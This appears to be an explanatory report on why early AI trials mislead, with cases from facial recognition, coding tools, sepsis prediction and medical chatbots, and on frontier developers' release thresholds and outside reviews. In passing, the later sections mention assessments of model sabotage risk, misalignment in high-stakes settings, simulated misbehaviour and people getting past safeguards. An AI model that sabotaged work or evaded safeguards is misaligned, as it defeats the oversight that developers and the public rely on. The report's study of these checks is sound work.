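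Yeung and Li argue that field trials must be responsible in three ways. Epistemic responsibility means designing a trial that can answer its question, with the purpose and criteria stated beforehand. Ethical responsibility means protecting people from harm, usually by getting their informed consent. Legal responsibility means having a lawful basis and respecting people's rights. Even the Berlin trial, which was epistemically the strongest of the four, had ethical problems. Its volunteers did not know that their transmitters also recorded speed and temperature, and the cameras scanned passengers who had not agreed to take part.

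Under European human rights law, police may interfere with people's privacy only where this is necessary and proportionate. It is hard to justify scanning thousands of faces in a trial that can't produce the knowledge it was meant to produce.

### Real-world testing under the EU's AI Act

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for testing certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on the market. A national authority must approve the provider's test plan. A test can last six months and can be extended once by another six. Participants must give informed consent, except in law enforcement when asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on them, and the testers must delete their data afterwards.

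A trial on the London model could hardly meet this condition, since an alert could lead to an arrest. Police would have to use the system to look only for volunteers, or let it run without acting on its alerts. The Act also bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, and Article 60 does not lift that ban.

When Yeung and Li wrote in 2025, the European Commission had not yet specified in detail what a testing plan must contain. They want the Commission to require all three kinds of responsibility. Article 60, which does not bind British police, applies from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable, although the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems.

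### British trials in 2025 and 2026

The University of Cambridge's 2025 test for Essex Police, which found that the system detected only about half of the people it should have, was much better designed than the earlier British trials. The researchers used actors whose identities they knew, as the Berlin testers had done with volunteers, so they could count misses and compare ethnic groups without guessing. Like the London trials, the test also took place during a real deployment, with the cameras, street and crowd of an ordinary police operation.

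The researchers also studied who appears on watchlists and whether the deployments affected crime. According to Big Brother Watch, they found no noticeable effect during the deployments or afterwards.

The test's timing was a bigger problem than its design, because Essex Police had been using the system since August 2024 and measured how often it missed people only after months of scanning the public. The force's published explanation of the results cites the national limit on false alerts but gives no minimum detection rate. Without a minimum, a force can accept a detection rate of 50% as easily as one of 90%.

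The force started using the system again in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's figures, which show no false matches among 353,000 faces. If those were all different people and police noticed every error, the false alert rate could be as high as one in 118,000, which is still very low. But the Cambridge study had found that the system's main weakness was failing to flag people on the watchlist, and the supplier's figures don't measure that.

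The Met's pilot in Croydon, from October 2025 to March 2026, repeated several faults of earlier trials. Police fixed cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of a shopping street and switched them on only when officers were nearby, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*. The Met said the technology led to 170 arrests and cut crime by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, according to IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*.

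That comparison can't show what caused the fall. Crime may have been falling in similar streets without cameras. If the Met chose Croydon after an unusually bad year, some improvement was likely anyway. The cameras also came with extra police attention, which can deter crime by itself. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 170 arrests mean the cameras ran for about 99 hours, or roughly 2% of the six months. The pilot could still have reduced crime at other times, by taking offenders off the street or making them wary of the area, but to show that, the Met would need to compare Croydon with similar streets without cameras.

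The arrests are better evidence, because each began with an alert. Some of the people arrested had avoided the police for years, including a woman wanted for more than 20. But the total doesn't show how many of the 170 the police would have caught anyway, or how many more they could have caught by spending the money differently. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met can't prove its claim of a greater impact on public safety without publishing what the deployments cost.

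A better pilot would not be much harder to run. The Met could switch the cameras on only on randomly chosen days, send the same number of officers on the other days, and compare arrests. The effect on crime may last beyond a single day, so to measure it, the Met could randomly choose which of a dozen or more similar streets get cameras. It could also add a few dozen volunteers to the watchlist to measure the detection rate. The Met and local businesses are planning another pilot in the West End, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. They could include all of these measures from the start.

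## Other AI trials compared with real use

Researchers have rechecked the early trial results of some other AI systems, either by running a better study or by watching people use the system at work. The cases here come from programming, hospitals, subway security and medical advice. Researchers are more likely to recheck results that look doubtful, so these cases can't show how often early trials mislead, but they show which mistakes made these trials misleading.

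### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

Early experiments with AI coding tools found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues object that most programming work isn't like this task, and that the AI had probably seen many similar servers in its training data (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

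Becker and colleagues ran a trial for METR on real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI than without it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before they started, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

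The trial also relied on developers' own reports of how long each job took. But noting the time spent on a job is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions, and random assignment made that estimate unnecessary.

Other workplace studies had found that output rose 14% to 51% with AI, measured by lines of code or by the number of changes that programmers submitted. In METR's trial, developers took longer to finish with AI but wrote 47% more lines relative to the expected length of the job, so a study that counted lines would have reported a big improvement.

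Becker and colleagues don't conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. These developers knew their projects unusually well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Someone starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code might have saved a lot of time.

In August 2025 METR began a second study with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. By then many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

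METR (2026) found that jobs took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). It considers these figures a poor guide to the real effect, which was probably larger. For example, if AI halves the time for half of all jobs and makes no difference to the rest, and all jobs would take equally long without it, the true saving is 25%. If developers keep half of the jobs that AI would speed up out of the study, the measured saving is only 17%.

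The second study used much the same design as the first, but developers' habits had changed by then. Such changes may cause problems for uplift trials too. If only the people who gain least from AI are willing to join a group without it, the trial will understate how much a model helps everyone else.

METR now also uses surveys, which are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to test by experiment. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the speed and value of their work, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

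### A sepsis warning that relied on doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

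In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives. Raising the threshold would also cause the model to miss more patients with sepsis.

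The problem began with how Epic defined the outcome its model was meant to predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and treated it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who has already recognised it.

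In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 stays at the same hospital to measure how much this mattered. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis patients flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
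| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some decline was likely even for a good model, since less is known about a patient early on. But the model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, which used the model in different ways, had published evidence that it helped patients. It may have helped, because an alert can still prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion.

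The model fell short of Epic's figures outside Michigan too. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Epic's figures for two other models, which predict readmission and death, were also too high. But its figure for a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate was 0.80, close to the 0.79 found in outside studies.

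### The replacement sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model that addressed the earlier problems with the method and that hospitals could adjust to their own patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. This time Epic's figures were about right, and too low for two of the four systems.

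Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of patients. The study included everyone seen in the emergency department, and many of them went home within hours. A model can easily give these patients low scores, which raises the AUROC. The old model also did better in this study than in earlier ones, with an AUROC of 0.84 at one site. The most useful comparison is therefore between the two models on the same patients, and the new one was better at every site.

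The model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% figure also leaves out some patients, because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count. At Michigan, the researchers excluded the 30% of sepsis cases that met the criteria in that period. Counting them as missed would reduce the detection rate there from 60% to about 42%.

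The study wasn't designed to measure whether the new model saves lives, so this is still unknown. The new results also shouldn't reassure patients at the more than 100 organisations that, by Epic's count, were still using the old model in August 2025.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, so Google developed software to look for the damage in photographs.

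In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) tested the software on stored photographs from the national screening programme. The software found 97% of cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the programme's graders, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. But the researchers left out 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%) because the software or the grader rated them too poor to judge.

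A clinic can't leave those patients out. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the software at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour. Slow internet connections also caused delays. One nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

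At first, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day. If a fifth of patients without the disease had a rejected image and the software wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, about 23% of them would make an unnecessary trip. The 2018 test could not have shown this, because its error rate covered only usable photographs. Beede (2020) says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure during the study so that specialists first checked rejected images against the patient's records.

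The software's accuracy held up well in practice, although people often cite this case as a laboratory success that failed in real use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a registered trial with 7,651 patients at nine clinics. The software found 91.4% of cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 92.7% in 2018 for roughly the same serious cases. The earlier figure of 97% is not directly comparable because it also covered milder disease.

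The early test probably predicted accuracy well because its photographs came from ordinary Thai screening and were taken with several makes of camera. It was less good at predicting the software's advantage over people. In 2018 the software's detection rate for serious cases was 32 percentage points above that of the regional graders, who included nurses and technicians. In the clinics it was less than 7 points above that of retina specialists. The gap shrank mainly because the specialists were better than the graders.

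### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried AI weapons scanners from Evolv at 20 subway stations. Evolv's chief executive had told investors that March that subways weren't a good place to use them. According to figures the police released in October, 2,749 scans over 30 days produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The police didn't say how many of the knives were illegal.

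About 4.3% of scans produced a false alarm, and about nine in ten alarms were false because very few passengers had a weapon. At that rate, scanning 20,000 passengers a day at one station would produce about 860 false alarms. The pilot averaged only about 92 scans a day across the whole subway, so the city learned little from it about how officers would cope in a rush hour.

As in the London facial recognition trials, the counts leave out misses. Police could have measured these by sending testers through the scanners with dummy guns and knives, as airports do. The counts also don't show whether the scanners were better than the random bag checks police already carried out. Police could have compared the two methods by alternating them at the same stations with the same number of officers.

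### Chatbots and people with symptoms

A more recent experiment tested whether members of the public could use chatbots to diagnose themselves. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots working alone identified the medical problem with 95% accuracy. When volunteers described the same problems to a chatbot in their own words, the rate fell below 35%, and those who used a chatbot did worse than those who searched the web.

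A test of the chatbots alone would have badly overstated their value to the public, largely because of how the volunteers asked their questions. A test with complete written cases doesn't require skill at asking questions. In the computer-based biology study, too, models alone often scored higher than novices who used them.

It isn't yet clear how well the result applies to real patients. The volunteers were acting out written scenarios and didn't feel the symptoms themselves. Someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms better, or might be too frightened or confused to describe them at all. The chatbots were also models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. A trial with people who are about to see a doctor could compare the chatbot's advice with the doctor's diagnosis.

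### Five faults and how they distort results

Most of the problems in these cases fall into five groups.

| Fault | Examples | Effect | Better design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrepresentative conditions | Usable eye photographs only; developers who hold back jobs | Can make the system look better or worse | Include every case that would arise in use, and count failures to get a result |
| Self-reported benefit | Developers' belief that AI saved 20% of their time | Can turn a loss into an apparent gain | Measure the same kind of work with and without the system |
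| No comparison group | Subway scanners | Leaves the added benefit unknown | Alternate the system with the existing method |
| Proxy outcome | Lines of code; sepsis dated from a doctor's response | Usually makes the system look better | Choose an outcome that the system can't improve without doing its job |
| Changed system | Newer coding tools; the second sepsis model | Makes an old result out of date | Run both versions on the same cases |

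The table shows effects for systems that are meant to help. In a dangerous capability evaluation, faults that hide a benefit are more worrying, as when the developers held back the jobs on which AI would have helped them most.

As with biased samples, more data would not have corrected these faults: Epic had 405,000 patient encounters and the wrong outcome.

Unlike the other faults, a change to the system can make a result outdated even if the original trial was sound. Testers can make the result easier to update by keeping the test cases and the scoring method. If a new version scores much higher on the same cases, the old result no longer describes it. Testers may still need a new trial with people to find out how much the improvement matters in use, since people may also have changed how they work with the system.

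## From test results to a release decision

A test result affects a release only if the developer has decided what to do about it. Many AI companies use rules of the form "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place before we release it". X is a capability threshold, and Y is a set of safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions or tighter security for the model's weights. Safeguards take months to build and models can improve between tests, so the developer also needs a test that gives a warning before a model reaches the threshold. The distance between the warning and the threshold is the safety margin.

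Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set this margin at a factor of six in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The warning was supposed to come while a model was still that far below the threshold.

How long such a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, because one year would bring two years of normal growth (9 × 9).

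| Margin | How long it lasts at 9-fold growth a year | At 81-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

With a sixfold margin and tests every six months, a developer would get a warning before a model crossed the threshold at the slower pace, but at the faster pace a model could go from below the warning level to above the threshold between two tests.

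Anthropic stopped specifying a sixfold margin in October 2024. It acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to provide that margin, and that it had no technique for making confident predictions about margins. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step. The new policy called for informal estimates of how further progress would affect scores. It also allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve their methods. These reasons are understandable, but uncertainty about how large a margin should be is normally a reason to make it larger.

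### How precisely three companies state the deciding result

The companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are the easiest to compare, because progress can be expressed as a rate. The table uses Anthropic's policy from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Company | What would reach the threshold | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of AI | Twice the pace |
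| OpenAI (its "Critical" level) | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Five times the pace |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | None |

OpenAI also has a lower threshold, which a model reaches if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

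Even a threshold with a number doesn't specify which test result would show that a model has reached it. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive. The biological thresholds are even vaguer. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to models that "significantly help" people, and OpenAI's refers to "meaningful" help for novices. If an uplift trial found that a model raised novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model had crossed either threshold.

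*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The overall scores are a poor guide to how precisely each company states which test result would decide a release. That is scored under risk analysis and evaluation, where OpenAI got 28% and Anthropic and Google DeepMind got 21% each. Most of Anthropic's overall lead over Google DeepMind came from governance, such as having an executive responsible for risk. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

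Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They scored whether a commitment existed, not its quality, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to ever be triggered. They also report that xAI dropped the specific thresholds in its draft policy from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

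Anthropic's score applies to a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise that Anthropic will follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research.

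Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay if necessary in two situations: when it clearly leads in developing a model past the AI-research threshold, or when every competitor with such a model has strong protections. The first may be rare, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals in place of the old rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments".

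### When models pass the tests that ruled a danger out

These policies were easier to apply when models failed the tests, because developers could release a model without deciding exactly where the threshold was. Once the best models pass, developers need another way to decide whether to release them.

Developers can rely on judgement. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it said that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) criticised the staff survey behind this decision and pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

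Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks, uplift trials and records of how people use earlier models. This helps most when the tests have different weaknesses. If three tests each independently miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If all three use the same poor prompts, they could all miss it nearly 20% of the time.

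A developer can also assume that the capability is present. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025 without establishing that it needed them, and OpenAI did the same in July for its ChatGPT agent's capabilities in biology. Anthropic later promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold requiring one.

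This approach works well when the safeguards exist and are affordable, because a mistake results in some needless restriction. Someone still has to test whether the safeguards hold. The approach is much harder to follow when the proper response to a capability would be to stop development, because the developer would be giving up a great deal based on an assumption.

### Trials that take longer than releases

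When benchmarks can't rule out a danger, an uplift trial is an obvious next step, but trials are slow. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial.

Luca Righetti, who worked on that trial, argues in a post for METR that researchers should run large trials on a separate schedule, about two a year at first, with several models in each. They would use the results to check what benchmark scores mean for real users. Developers would still run benchmarks on every new model.

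Suppose trials start every January and July and take three months to produce results. A model that comes out in late June will have a result about three months later, but one that just misses the January trial will wait almost nine months. The developer therefore has to be able to act on a late result. Righetti thinks this is tolerable for a closed model if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards. (It can't take back advice that someone has already saved.)

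He says the proposal doesn't fit irreversible releases, which would include publishing a model's weights. It also doesn't fit cases where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the wait for the next trial is too long. In those cases a developer would need strong evidence before release, even if that meant a delay.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than people might expect. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts the Virology Capabilities Test at $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheap to run again, but models now often beat them within months. Staff are scarcer than money, since the trial took four people's full attention for more than a year. Righetti adds that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is easy. However, finding out which model helped would require a separate group for each, and so many more participants.

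Repeating the trial would have one clear advantage, because researchers now know roughly how well novices do without AI. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial of the same size would have about a 75% chance of detecting such a rise, which is far better than its chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

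The same design won't cover every threat. A trial of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would need participants who are hard to recruit, a measure of success for work nobody has done before, and stricter oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to decide which results would lead them to turn on the safeguards.

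### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on what it expects "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy covers a doubling in the pace of progress, whether the company observes it or expects it.

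The pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. For example, if other sources of progress weakened enough to halve the pace but AI made up the difference, AI would be doubling the rate of progress without meeting the threshold.

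In a separate assessment covering what Anthropic had observed by October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both ranges extend below and above 2, so it remains unclear from these figures whether the pace had doubled.

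METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled and other factors explain a fifth of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of only about 1.7. METR also warned that the index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

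Well-informed people also disagreed about whether earlier models had crossed the threshold, even though it included a number. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the unpublished version implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' later assessment, thought it had.

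It makes sense to act on a forecast here, because benchmark scores measure models after the research behind them is finished. A company that waits for the scores to show a doubling will respond late. But outsiders can't check the forecast, since the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. They could have checked a statement such as "we think there is a 70% chance that progress will be 2.5 times the old rate by March."

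Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plans at this point include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for threats, and doing ambitious security research. It also promises a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. Because Anthropic's determination rests on future models, it isn't clear whether that promise applies yet.

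Anthropic has since moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its policy did not clearly require this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and not a response to any incident.

### What outside reviewers can see and publish

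For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. In the assessment, METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

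Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is plausible, but the public has to take it on trust. A second group of reviewers could examine the same evidence and publish only whether they agree with METR. This would give readers a check without revealing the details.

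The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had tighter restrictions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company with a veto could publish favourable reviews and block the others, and readers would have no way of knowing.

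Anthropic's rules for full outside reviews are stronger. Reviewing organisations can't have a financial interest in the company, and reviewers can criticise it freely as long as they leave out confidential details. But their criticism may come too late to affect the decision under review. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, when the chief executive has already approved it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending it.

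### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

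California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because it is much harder to violate a statement that they "may consider" withholding a model that scores above 20% on a test than a promise to withhold it.

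Neither law sets a score above which a developer must withhold a model. Mathur reports that Amodei has called for legislation that goes further. Under it, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release, or even training, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

### Checking the forecasts afterwards

A release decision depends on predictions about what people will be able to do with the model, how well the safeguards will hold and how quickly the next model will improve. Some developers have begun to check these predictions. OpenAI compared the rates of misbehaviour in its simulations with what happened after release. Anthropic's policy requires the company to reconsider, in each risk report, any decisions it has made since the previous report to use important new models internally. The policy also provides for an outside review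 about once a year, but the review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right.

Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration show why such checks matter. In about six weeks, the published figure rose from at least 1.5 in the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, then to 1.9 in METR's assessment. METR's figure was higher partly because it included unreleased models. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

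If no catastrophe follows a release, that is very weak evidence that the decision was right. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to leave the yearly chance of a major attack at 1% or to raise it to 3%. After a year without an attack, the probability that the model raised the risk falls only from 50% to 49.5%.

Developers can learn much more from predictions about common events, such as how long outsiders take to get past the safeguards or how the next model scores on the same tests. For each test, they could publish a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the next model's score, then compare it with the actual score at the next release. If far fewer than 80% of the scores fall inside their ranges, and most of the rest are above them, the developer's safety margin is probably too small.
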